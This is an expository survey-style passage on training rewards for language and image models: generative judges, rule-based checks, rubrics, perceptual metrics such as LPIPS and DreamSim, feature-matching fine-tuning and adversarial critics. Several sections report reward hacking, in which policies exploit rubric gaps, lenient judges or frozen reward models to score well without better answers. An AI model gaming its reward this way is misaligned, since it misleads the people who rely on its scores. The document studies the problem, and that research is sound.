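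A generative judge can work through a problem in writing before it gives a verdict. *S2J* (2025) makes its judge solve the user's problem before comparing two answers, and rewards the judge during training both for solving the problem and for reaching the right verdict. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that DeepSeek included the reasoning behind each reward in its preference data, which helped to reduce reward hacking on some tasks. The drawback is that a generative judge uses more compute, since it may write hundreds of tokens about every answer the policy samples, while a scalar model only reads each answer once.

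### Why programs took over in maths and code

In mathematics and programming, developers have largely replaced preference models with programs. The policy puts its final answer in a box and a program compares it with the known solution, or a compiler runs the policy's code against test cases. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that DeepSeek used such rules wherever it could because they resist manipulation. A confident tone or tidy layout may raise a preference model's score for a wrong answer, but it doesn't affect whether the answer matches the known solution. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward-based training, says that rule-based rewards became more widely popular after the success of DeepSeek-R1.

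A checkable reward has limits even in mathematics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that a right-or-wrong reward doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning, so a correct answer reached through spurious steps gets the full reward. *Sailing by the Stars* also reports a finding that random and even incorrect rewards can work as well as correct ones for some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math. For those models, a rise in accuracy doesn't prove that checking the answers caused it.

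Outside such fields there is often nothing to check, so DeepSeek kept a learned reward model for creative writing. It also used one for questions whose known answer is free text, since a program can't easily tell whether two differently worded answers agree. *MatrixReward* (2026) says the reward for an open-ended answer has to cover whether the answer follows the instructions, sticks to the facts, stays relevant and is well presented.

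### Rubrics

A rubric extends the idea of a checkable answer to questions that don't have one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, with a reference answer as a guide. A judge model then decides whether the policy's answer meets each criterion. In one version of the method, the reward is

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j,

where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not, and w_j is the criterion's weight. With a single criterion that a program can check, this is the reward used in mathematics.

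Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever. The essential criterion (weight 1.0) is that the answer explains when to seek urgent care. An important criterion (0.7) is that it gives a correct dose of medicine, an optional one (0.3) is that it mentions fluids, and a pitfall criterion (0.9) is that it doesn't recommend aspirin. An answer that meets all of these except the dose scores 2.2/2.9, or 0.76.

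An answer that leaves out urgent care but meets the other three criteria gets 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. An answer that covers urgent care and avoids aspirin but omits dose and fluids gets the same score, although a doctor would hardly call the two equally good. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem and borrows a statistical model from exam scoring that treats the whole pattern of verdicts as evidence about quality. This method scored 1.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO.

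Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark from 1 to 10. On 1,000 held-out medical prompts from the HealthBench benchmark, the policy trained this way scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% when the judge had no rubric and 31.7% when it had a reference answer instead. Criteria written for each prompt worked better than a fixed list of general criteria. HealthBench grades by rubric, which favours a policy trained on rubrics. None of the baselines used a reward model trained on preferences, so the results are stronger evidence for rubrics over unguided judges than for rubrics over preference models.

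### What a rubric leaves out

An obvious objection to rubrics is that they reward only what their writers included. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, using a judge that applied the rubrics fairly accurately. Three stronger models then compared the policy's answers from before and after training. They chose the new answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but chose the old answers on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, but conciseness had fallen by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85.

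Mahmoud and colleagues also found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% to errors or faults it should avoid. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. They present this as a likely but unproven explanation, and they trained only once per setting. Training with rubrics does not always make answers longer. In *Autorubric* (2026), training on expert-written criteria for following instructions raised the average rubric score slightly while answers became a third shorter.

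Defenders of rubrics reply that a scalar score has the same gaps, but nobody can see them. Gunjal and colleagues say that preference-based reward models tend to overfit to length, formatting and the biases of their labellers. Stiennon and colleagues found their model's bias towards length by having people edit summaries and checking the scores, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues found the imbalance in their rubrics by sorting the criteria into categories. Developers can also correct a rubric by adding a line to it. *EvoRS* (2026) describes recent methods that generate or revise criteria during training, some in response to what the policy has started to produce.

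Readable criteria do not make the judge's verdicts reliable, though. Mahmoud and colleagues used a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and examined the medical criteria it newly marked as met from one checkpoint to the next. All three stronger models rejected 39% of these verdicts early in training and 65% by the end. With the better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. A common mistake was to accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

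Developers can also combine the two kinds of reward. In *AUTORULE*, Wang and Xiong (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 explain the preferences in 256 labelled pairs and turned the explanations into a short list of rules. They then added the share of rules an answer satisfied to a scalar reward model's score. The resulting policy beat GPT-4 in 21.6% of comparisons after adjustment for length, against 16.8% for the best policy trained on the scalar score alone. Their judge counted a rule as satisfied only if the answer was also concise, so part of the gain may have come from that condition rather than the rules.

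## The case for comparing in feature space

Reward models need people to compare answers, and rubrics need someone to write criteria. A feature-space distance needs only reference samples and an existing network, usually one trained for another purpose. Developers hope that the network already ignores many of the differences people ignore, so that they don't have to collect new judgements.

The striped picture from earlier shows how comparing features can help. If the only feature is the average absolute difference in brightness between horizontally adjacent pixels, its value is 1 for both versions of the stripes and 0 for the grey card. The squared feature distance is therefore 0 between the two striped pictures and 1 between stripes and grey, whereas pixel error put the grey card closer. But a checkerboard with one-pixel squares also has a value of 1, so this feature can't distinguish it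 from the stripes. Real networks have thousands of features, which leaves fewer such pictures that the features can't tell apart but doesn't rule them out.

### Perceptual losses

Johnson, Alahi and Li (2016), in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, trained networks to enlarge small photographs by a factor of four or eight. To avoid the blurred averages that a pixel loss favours, they used a perceptual loss, which relies on a second, frozen network. They chose VGG-16, a classifier trained on the labelled photographs of the ImageNet dataset. The training program passes the output ŷ and the target y through VGG-16 and compares the activations at a chosen layer j:

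ℓ(ŷ, y) = ‖φ_j(ŷ) − φ_j(y)‖² / (C_j H_j W_j).

The layer has C_j channels, each responding to one kind of pattern at H_j × W_j positions in the image. Dividing the sum of squared differences by C_j × H_j × W_j gives the average squared difference per activation. Because VGG-16 is differentiable, the gradient runs back through it to every pixel of the output, and from there to the policy's weights. By contrast, a reward model used with a policy-gradient method provides only one number per image.

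The choice of layer affects which differences between images the loss measures. When Johnson and colleagues searched for an image that matched a photograph's activations in an early layer, the result looked the same as the photograph. Matching a later layer preserved the content and overall layout but not the colour, texture or exact shapes. To enlarge images, they used a fairly early layer.

They then compared two networks with the same architecture, data and training procedure, one trained with the pixel loss and the other with the perceptual loss. The perceptual loss gave sharper eyelashes and clearer horses' legs, but left a faint cross-hatch pattern, visible under magnification. The pixel loss gave fewer artefacts and a better peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). PSNR is pixel error on another scale, so the network trained on pixel error was bound to score better on it. The comparison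 rests on example pictures, with no ratings from viewers.

Johnson and colleagues also trained networks to repaint photographs in the style of a given painting. For style, they used a second loss that multiplies the activations of each pair of channels and averages the products over all positions. These averages record which patterns occur together but not where, so matching them reproduces a painting's textures without its layout. In the repainted photographs, people and cats stayed recognizable, while backgrounds sometimes warped beyond recognition. They say this is probably because VGG-16 had learned features for people and animals from its training photographs. A perceptual loss preserves what the pretrained network learned to recognize, so it may miss other things viewers care about.

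### LPIPS, layer by layer

Developers had adopted perceptual losses because the pictures looked good. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, tested whether the distances agree with people, and turned them into the metric LPIPS. For two image patches x and x₀, the formula is

d(x, x₀) = Σ_l (1 / (H_l W_l)) Σ_p ‖w_l ⊙ (a_lp(x) − a_lp(x₀))‖².

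The calculation has these steps:

1. Pass both patches through a classifier such as AlexNet and keep the activations of several layers (five for AlexNet).
2. At each position p of layer l, scale the list of channel activations to length 1. This gives a_lp.
3. Subtract one patch's list from the other's and multiply each channel's difference by that channel's weight in w_l (the symbol ⊙ stands for this channel-by-channel multiplication).
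4. Square the results and add them up over the channels.
5. Average over the positions in the layer, then add up the layers.

Suppose a layer has one position and two channels, with activations (3, 4) for one patch and (4, 3) for the other. Scaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which differ by 0.2 in each channel. If both weights are 1, the layer adds 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 to the distance. If people care less about the second channel and its weight is 0.5, the layer adds 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. Activations of (6, 8) would scale to the same values as (3, 4), because scaling removes overall strength and leaves only the mix of patterns.

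Zhang and colleagues learned the weights from human choices and left the classifier unchanged. For AlexNet, they had to learn only 1,152 weights, one per channel. They kept every weight at or above zero, because a larger difference in a feature should never make two patches count as more similar. About half of the weights ended up at exactly zero, with the highest share in the first layer (80%) and the lowest in the last (28%).

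### The human test

The human choices came from a two-alternative test. People saw a 64 × 64 pixel patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. Each choice took about three seconds. Some distortions were artificial, such as blur, noise, shifts and the errors of small neural networks. Others came from real algorithms for enlarging, deblurring or colouring images, or for adding frames to video. The dataset, called BAPPS, has about 484,000 judgements. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, a 2026 study, still uses it to test low-level similarity.

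The table gives the percentage of human choices that each measure matched. Guessing would score 50%. The structural similarity index (SSIM) is an older formula that compares local patterns of brightness and contrast.

| Measure | Artificial distortions | Real algorithms | All test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 68.9 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| SSIM | 69.7 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| Untrained network | 70.6 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
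| AlexNet, all weights equal | 76.8 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet, learned weights) | 78.7 | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| AlexNet, whole network retrained on the judgements | 80.6 | 64.3 | 69.7 |
| People | 82.6 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

A metric that always predicted the majority choice would score higher than the human row, which is often called the human ceiling but shows how often people agree with each other. If four out of five people choose the first patch, a metric that also chooses it agrees with 80% of them. A person who chooses it with probability 0.8 agrees with the others only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

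Over all test sets, LPIPS closes about three-fifths of the gap between pixel distance and human performance. On the outputs of real algorithms, which matter more for training, it closes just over half. Most of the gain comes from the pretrained features and very little from the human judgements, since AlexNet with equal weights was already within a point of LPIPS. The features have to be learned, because the untrained network was barely better than pixel distance, but the training task mattered little. A network trained to solve jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, with no human labels, reached 68.1%.

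Retraining the whole of AlexNet on the judgements makes it more like a reward model, with millions of parameters fitted to people's choices. The retrained network did better than LPIPS on the kinds of distortion it had trained on, but worse on real algorithms, where it fell below AlexNet with equal weights. The differences are about a point, and for VGG full retraining beat equal weights, though not learned ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training directly on human similarity judgements doesn't necessarily work as well as using features learned on a harder task. This is the best evidence in their study for keeping the feature extractor frozen.

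### DreamSim and larger differences

A patch of 64 × 64 pixels is too small to show most changes in pose or layout. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) built a metric for whole images in *DreamSim*. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 100,000 sets of three images, each set from a single prompt such as "An image of a [category]". People chose which of two images in a set was more similar to the third, the reference. Fu and colleagues showed each set to up to ten people over successive rounds and dropped it as soon as anyone disagreed. They kept the 20,019 sets with at least six unanimous votes.

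The metric joins the features of three large vision models. DINO learned from images without labels (its features can also serve as the input to a discriminator), while CLIP and OpenCLIP learned to match images with captions. The distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors. Fu and colleagues then adjusted the models with a small set of added parameters, under 1% of each model's size, using the loss

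max(0, 0.05 − (d_rejected − d_chosen)).

If the chosen image is at distance 0.30 and the other at 0.32, the gap is 0.02 and the loss is 0.03. Once the gap reaches 0.05, the loss is zero and the set no longer changes the model.

On sets held out from training, PSNR agreed with people 57.1% of the time, SSIM 57.3%, LPIPS 70.7% and unadjusted DINO 90.1%. The three models combined reached 90.8% before adjustment and 96.2% after it. These figures are not comparable with those for LPIPS on BAPPS, because the votes here were unanimous and the highest possible score was therefore 100%. Discarding four-fifths of the sets removed the cases in which people disagree, so the test does not measure performance on those.

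Adjusting the features on this data made them agree better with people on BAPPS, but worse on THINGS, a dataset about whether two objects belong to similar categories. DreamSim also still scored slightly below LPIPS on two standard tests of image quality. Similarity depends on which aspect is compared, a problem Zhang and colleagues had already illustrated by asking whether a red circle is closer to a red square or to a blue circle. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) proposes a metric that takes a text prompt naming the aspect to compare, such as lighting, pose or background.

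Fu and colleagues also put the distance under some optimization pressure by changing the pixels of a random image to reduce its distance to a target image. The resulting images matched the target's colours, shapes and content better with DreamSim than with DINO or OpenCLIP, although the researchers judged this only by eye.

More recent work uses DreamSim mainly for evaluation. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) tested whether metrics, like people, rate two crops of a real texture as closer than a real crop and a generated one. DreamSim did so more consistently than LPIPS or DISTS, another learned metric. In *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark for illustrated stories, the average DreamSim distance to the true next picture correlated at −0.91 with the scores of three AI judges across 32 system configurations. The agreement is close, but it is with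 AI judges and uses averages for whole systems, so it doesn't show how well DreamSim matches human judgement or ranks two individual pictures.

### Comparing whole sets of images

LPIPS and DreamSim need a target for each output. A developer who wants realistic faces has many real photographs but no single correct face. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) for this case. It passes the real images and a large number of generated ones (50,000 in the original work) through the classifier Inception-v3. For each set it then computes the average feature vector m and the covariance matrix C, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. With subscript r for the real images,

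FID = ‖m − m_r‖² + Tr(C + C_r − 2(C C_r)^(1/2)),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. This is the squared Fréchet distance between two normal (bell-shaped) distributions with those averages and covariances.

With a single feature, FID reduces to the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose the feature has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in the real images. If a generator makes only near-average pictures, they might match the average but have a standard deviation of 0.5. The FID is then 0 + 1.5² = 2.25, which penalizes the missing variety even though each picture may look fine.

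FID depends only on the averages and covariances of the features. If a single feature is −1 in half of the real images and 1 in the other half, a generator whose feature follows a bell curve with the same average and standard deviation has an FID of 0, though most of its pictures fall between the two real types. In the original tests, FID rose steadily as the researchers added more noise, blur, black rectangles or swirls to images, or mixed more unrelated photographs into a set of faces. The tests did not involve training a policy to lower FID, which rewards the policy for exploiting whatever the features leave out.

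### What matching features guarantees

The argument for comparing averages of features goes back to Abbeel and Ng (2004). Suppose that a person's judgement of an output x is

J(x) = w·φ(x) + e(x),

where φ(x) is the feature vector, w is a list of weights and the error e(x) is never larger than ε in either direction. Let μ_π be the average feature vector of the policy's outputs and μ_ref that of the references. Averaging J over each set and subtracting gives

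E_π[J] − E_ref[J] = w·(μ_π − μ_ref) + (E_π[e] − E_ref[e]).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of w·(μ_π − μ_ref) is at most the length of w times the length of the gap Δμ = μ_π − μ_ref. Each average error lies between −ε and ε, so the two can differ by at most 2ε. Therefore

|E_π[J] − E_ref[J]| ≤ ‖w‖·‖Δμ‖ + 2ε.

If ‖w‖ = 2, ‖Δμ‖ = 0.05 and ε = 0.3, the bound is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. The 0.6 comes from what the features miss. Training can reduce Δμ but not ε, so even a perfect match would lower the bound only to 0.6. For a perceptual loss, which compares one output with one target, the same argument holds with φ(x) − φ(y) in place of Δμ.

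This result is useful because it doesn't require knowing w. It covers every judge whose weight vector has a norm of at most 2, whether that judge cares mostly about colour or mostly about shape. The last layer of a reward model is also a list of weights on features, but training has to estimate those weights and may put too much weight on answer length. Under feature matching, answers longer than the references would create a gap in any feature that tracks answer length.

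But the guarantee depends on the error bound ε, which nobody has measured for the networks in use. The bound has to hold for every output the policy might produce, including strange ones, so a good agreement rate on BAPPS doesn't establish it. A policy in training, or someone deliberately attacking LPIPS, could reach the outputs where the error is large.

Because the bound works in both directions, a policy that closely matches the references can't be much worse than they are on average, but it can't be much better either, except in ways the features miss. A reward model has no such limit, as the summaries of Stiennon and colleagues showed. Feature matching is therefore most useful when the references are already as good as developers want.

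### Energy-based fine-tuning for text

*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) applies feature-space comparison to language models in a method called energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT). In cross-entropy training, the model always predicts the next token of a reference text. In use, it continues its own text, so an early mistake can lead it into contexts that were rare in training. EBFT aims to address this by having the model write its own continuation during training and comparing that with the reference in feature space.

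The feature extractor is a frozen copy of the starting model. It reads the prompt followed by a continuation, and the training program takes the last token's activations from the layers at 25%, 50% and 75% of the model's depth. The program scales each of the three vectors to length 1 and joins them end to end into one vector φ. Jelassi and colleagues chose these depths because early layers hold surface information and the final layers are specialized for predicting the next token, while middle layers hold more of the meaning and structure.

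For each prompt, the loss is the squared distance between the average features of the policy's continuations and the average features of good ones, or ‖Δμ‖² in the notation above. The dataset usually has only one reference y per prompt, so the second average is unknown. Using φ(y) in its place raises the expected loss by an amount that depends on how much good continuations vary and not on the policy, so on average the gradient stays the same. Expanding the square gives

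‖μ_π − φ(y)‖² = ‖μ_π‖² − 2μ_π·φ(y) + ‖φ(y)‖².

Differentiating this with respect to the policy leads to a reward for each sampled continuation. The policy writes n continuations ŷ_1 to ŷ_n, and the reward of continuation j is

r_j = 2φ(ŷ_j)·φ(y) − (2/(n − 1)) Σ_{k≠j} φ(ŷ_j)·φ(ŷ_k).

The alignment term, before the minus sign, is large when the continuation resembles the reference. The diversity term, after the minus sign, lowers the reward of a continuation that resembles the policy's other samples. A policy-gradient update then uses these rewards.

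Suppose the reference has features (1, 0) and the policy writes two continuations with features (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The inner product of the two samples' features is 0.6, so the diversity term is 1.2 for both. The first sample has an alignment term of 2 and a reward of 2 − 1.2 = 0.8. The second has an alignment term of 1.2 and a reward of 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. Training makes the first more likely. If the policy later writes (1, 0) both times, each sample gets 2 − 2 = 0, so writing it more often no longer increases the reward.

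The diversity term matters when several continuations are good. The earlier sentence about the postponed meeting continued with "Friday" 70% of the time and "Monday" 30%. If the two words have the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), then on alignment alone "Friday" would get an average reward of 1.4 and "Monday" 0.6, so the policy would learn to write "Friday" every time. With the diversity term, a policy that always writes "Friday" gets 1.4 − 2 = −0.6 for it, and would get 0.6 for an occasional "Monday". The two rewards are equal, at zero, when the policy writes "Friday" 70% of the time. As Jelassi and colleagues point out, EBFT therefore has the same optimum as cross-entropy for single tokens with separate features like these. But if the frozen network gave "Friday" and "Monday" nearly identical features, the wrong proportions would hardly affect the loss.

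The experiments used a modified reward. The features were first whitened, meaning they were rescaled so that a few directions could not dominate the rest, and the alignment term was normalized. Most runs used continuations of only eight tokens, which keeps the compute needed for sampling fairly low.

### Results on code and translation

Jelassi and colleagues compared EBFT with two other methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the model on the references with cross-entropy. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewarded programs for passing all their unit tests and translations for their BLEU score, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference translation. The policy was a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B for code and Llama-3.2-1B for translation. The table shows the best result for each method when training began from the base model. COMET is a learned score for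 translation quality.

| Test | Base model | SFT | RLVR | EBFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding questions: most likely answer correct | 48.4% | 48.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% |
| Coding questions: at least one of 16 answers correct | 71.5% | 72.8% | 75.2% | 77.1% |
| Coding after training on raw code: most likely answer correct | 47.3% | 50.4% | not applicable | 54.8% |
| Translation: COMET | 0.644 | 0.717 | 0.697 | 0.725 |
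| Coding questions: cross-entropy on held-out references (lower is better) | 0.338 | 0.289 | 0.774 | 0.207 |

EBFT clearly beat SFT on code and roughly matched RLVR. It ran no unit tests during training but did use reference solutions, so it needed different information from RLVR, not simply less. It also worked on raw code without tests, where RLVR can't compute a reward. On programming languages absent from the training data, SFT lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 46.5%, while EBFT raised it to 52.4%.

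The comparison with RLVR is closer than the table suggests. When RLVR started from a model that had been through one pass of SFT, it got 52.9% of single sampled answers right on the coding questions, against 51.0% for EBFT. It also had the best BLEU score for translation, which is unsurprising because BLEU was its reward. BLEU is a rough proxy, so the translation results compare two proxies rather than a proxy with a true check.

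The last row of the table is the oddest result because SFT trains directly on cross-entropy yet scored worse on it than EBFT. Jelassi and colleagues explain that matching whitened features approximates a sequence-level form of cross-entropy when the policy is already close to the data. On raw code the two methods were nearly equal (0.499 for EBFT and 0.501 for SFT). RLVR had much worse cross-entropy than the base model, and its outputs had faults consistent with this, such as programs that called functions they never defined and translations that ran on into lists of other languages.

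Tests of the feature extractor make it less clear why EBFT works. Replacing the frozen 1.5-billion-parameter copy with a 7-billion-parameter model made little difference. Giving the extractor random weights hurt performance only modestly, and less than removing the whitening did. In the LPIPS tests, by contrast, an untrained network lost nearly all of the advantage over pixel distance. Part of EBFT's gain may therefore come from training on the policy's own continuations rather than from what the features have learned about meaning.

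EBFT also takes more compute per update than SFT, because the policy has to generate text. Jelassi and colleagues tried it only on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on one coding benchmark rose at all three sizes they tested, from 55% to 69% for the largest.

None of these tasks tests human preference. Unit tests check whether a program works, and COMET and BLEU are automatic scores. Nobody compared EBFT's answers with those of a policy trained on a preference reward model, or asked users which answers they found more helpful.

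## The case for a critic trained alongside the model

EBFT's feature extractor, like most reward models, stays frozen during training, so its initial errors persist. A policy that finds outputs that a frozen model scores too highly can keep producing them. Supporters of a critic that keeps learning regard this as the main weakness of a frozen model. An updated critic trains on the outputs that the policy exploits, which a frozen model never trained on.

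Updating a reward model takes new human comparisons, which Christiano and colleagues collected throughout training. A discriminator doesn't need them, because its labels only indicate whether an output came from the references or the policy, and the training program can assign those labels automatically.

### The adversarial game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced this kind of training. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has two parts. The generator, which is the policy here, turns random noise into an output such as a picture. The discriminator D looks at a picture y and outputs D(y), its estimate of the probability that y came from the training data. Both networks train on the same quantity,

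V = E_ref[log D(y)] + E_π[log(1 − D(y))],

where the first average runs over reference samples and the second over the policy's outputs. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of real pictures and a batch of generated ones.
2. Adjust the discriminator's weights to raise V.
3. Generate new pictures and adjust the generator's weights to lower V, using the gradient that runs back through the discriminator to the pixels.

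Goodfellow and colleagues alternated one discriminator update with one generator update, because training the discriminator to completion in every round would have taken too much computation and made it overfit.

Early in training, the discriminator rejects generated pictures with near certainty, which leaves the generator little to learn from. If D(y) = 0.01, a small increase in the discriminator's raw score (its output before the function σ) changes log(1 − D) by only 0.01 times that increase, but changes log D by 0.99 times as much. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to raise log D instead of lowering log(1 − D). This has the same end point, but the gradient in this case is about a hundred times stronger.

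### What the best discriminator measures

Let p(y) be the probability of output y among the references and π(y) its probability under the policy. With equal numbers of references and policy outputs, y contributes

p(y) log D(y) + π(y) log(1 − D(y))

to V. Setting the derivative with respect to D(y) to zero gives p(y)/D(y) = π(y)/(1 − D(y)), so the best discriminator is

D\*(y) = p(y) / (p(y) + π(y)).

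Dividing D\* by 1 − D\* and taking the logarithm gives

log(D\*(y) / (1 − D\*(y))) = log(p(y) / π(y)).

The left side is the discriminator's raw score. A perfect discriminator therefore measures how much more common an output is among the references than among the policy's outputs, on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the references give A 80% of the time and B 20%. The table shows a perfect discriminator's raw scores as the policy changes.

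| Policy's probabilities for A and B | Score of A | Score of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 1.39 | −1.39 | 2.77 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.47 | −0.92 | 1.39 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | −0.12 | 0.69 | −0.81 |

In the first row, A is four times as common among the references as in the policy's output and B is a quarter as common, so the gap between their scores is log 4 − log(1/4) = log 16, or about 2.77. Training on these scores makes A more likely, and the gap shrinks as the policy approaches the references. If the policy overshoots, as in the last row, B scores higher and training makes B more likely.

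If the developers froze the discriminator at the first row, the gap would stay at 2.77, and a policy trained on that score alone would end up always answering A. A KL penalty could prevent this. With β = 1, the formula for the optimal policy in the DPO derivation multiplies each answer's starting probability by the exponential of its score. This gives 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for A and 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2 for B, which matches the references exactly.

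So a perfect discriminator would never need updating, provided β was 1. The argument for updating depends on real discriminators being imperfect. A network can estimate the ratio well only for outputs similar to those it has trained on, and its initial training data doesn't include what the policy will produce later.

### When the policy matches the references

Once the two distributions match, D\* is 1/2 for every output and the training signal disappears. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that this is the game's only optimum. With the best discriminator, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that is zero only when the distributions are the same. In the two-answer case, V falls from −1.00 in the first row of the table to −log 4, or about −1.39, when the two distributions match.

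A real discriminator still gives slightly different scores at that point, but only because of noise, which GRPO would amplify to full strength when it divides by the standard deviation. The proof also assumes that training can adjust the policy's probabilities directly, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not carry over to neural networks.

Quality also plays no part in the derivation. Suppose A is a popular misconception that 80% of the references repeat, and B is the correct answer. The scores in the table would stay the same, so the discriminator would train a policy that usually answered B to usually answer A. A reward model fitted to the choices of people who recognize the correct answer would push the policy towards B. A discriminator rewards resemblance to the references, including their faults, and like feature matching, it does not reward the policy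 for surpassing them.

In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) cite earlier work arguing that an unconstrained discriminator can also reject generated pictures because of errors that people can't see.

### The discriminator as a reward

A GAN's generator learns from a gradient that passes back through the generated image. Text consists of discrete tokens, so a gradient cannot pass through it. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because it needs only a score for each output.

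*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) used a discriminator in this way to train simulated robots. The policy learns from a fixed set of recordings of an expert, without a reward. The simplest approach, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. As in cross-entropy training, early mistakes can lead the policy into situations missing from the data.

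An older alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour and then trains a policy on it. Ho and Ermon proved that this amounts to matching the expert's occupancy measure, which is how often a policy encounters each situation and takes each action there. The way a method measures the mismatch depends on which reward functions it allows. Earlier methods allowed only weighted sums of hand-chosen features, which can fail if no such sum explains the expert's behaviour. GAIL allows a much wider class, and the mismatch becomes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which a discriminator can estimate.

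GAIL runs the policy and updates the discriminator on the policy's and the expert's actions. It then updates the policy with −log(1 − D) as the reward, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert. In the first row of the two-answer table, this reward is 1.61 for A and 0.22 for B. The gap is half as large as with the log-ratio, but A still scores higher. GAIL also limits the KL divergence between successive policies to keep a noisy gradient from changing the policy too much at once.

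Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks whose true reward they knew but hid from the policy. GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, however few recordings of the expert it had. On the hardest task, making a humanoid figure walk, it matched the expert with every amount of data, while behavioural cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Two methods based on hand-chosen features did worse than random actions on Ant, a four-legged robot. Behavioural cloning needed fewer recordings than GAIL on only one task, Reacher.

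These results favour a learned discriminator over hand-chosen features, though not necessarily over the features of a large pretrained network. Training with GAIL also took about as much practice in the simulator as training the experts on the true reward.

Because a perfect discriminator ends up outputting 1/2 for every input, the final discriminator may be of little use as a judge. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) says that GAIL does not recover the reward function. By contrast, developers can reuse a reward model after training.

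### Does a more accurate critic give better pictures?

The Jensen–Shannon divergence has a drawback as a training target. It takes its largest value whenever two distributions do not overlap, whether they are close together or far apart, so a near-perfect discriminator gives the generator almost no gradient. Wasserstein GANs aim to replace it with the Wasserstein distance, the least average movement needed to turn the generated pictures into the real ones, where moving one picture to another costs the pixel distance between them. An equivalent formula is

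W = max (E_ref[f(y)] − E_π[f(y)]),

where the maximum runs over all critics f whose score changes by no more than the pixel distance between any two pictures. In practice f is a neural network, and the common version, WGAN-GP, enforces the limit approximately with a penalty on the network's gradient.

Stanczuk and colleagues found that WGAN-GP does not come close to measuring the Wasserstein distance. They took two fixed sets of 10,000 small photographs with a true distance of 41.21 and trained the critic for 300,000 updates, far more than it would get for any one version of a generator. Its estimate was still only about a tenth of the true distance.

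They then trained face generators with two kinds of critic. One used the c-transform, which estimates the distance between a batch of real pictures and a batch of generated ones very accurately. The other, WGAN-GP, estimated it poorly. The generators trained with the c-transform produced blurry faces, while those trained with WGAN-GP produced realistic ones.

This is partly because a distance between small batches can be lower for average pictures than for realistic ones. Suppose pictures have two pixels, each black (0) or white (1) at random, and a batch holds one picture. A perfect generator's picture is on average 0.85 away from the real one, while a plain grey picture is always 0.71 away, so grey gets the lower loss. The perfect generator would have a distance of 0 over the whole distribution. Stanczuk and colleagues found that copies of the average face were closer to a batch of real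 face photographs than a second batch of real ones was.

Using larger batches isn't practical. Even for a simple 20-dimensional distribution, they estimate that reaching an error of 0.1 would take more than 10²⁰ samples. They also tried a smoothed version of the distance that needs far fewer samples, but the faces were still blurry. They therefore mostly blame pixel distance, which ranks pictures differently from how people do.

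This suggests that a learned critic can be useful because it departs from the distance it was meant to compute. A convolutional network responds to spatial patterns that pixel distance ignores. Limiting how sharply the critic's score can change seems to help regardless of the training formula. The log-ratio derivation needs the same caution because it describes a perfect discriminator, which no one trains in practice. The comparison of faces relies on example pictures rather than viewer ratings, and it doesn't show that an accurate distance between good features would also fail.

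WGAN-GP's loss did not fall as its pictures improved, because it measures how the generator is doing against the current critic. Developers who train with a critic that keeps changing need another way to tell whether the policy is getting better.

### RARO

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) applies the adversarial game to language models that reason before answering. Its method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), needs only questions with expert answers, without preference labels or a program that checks answers.

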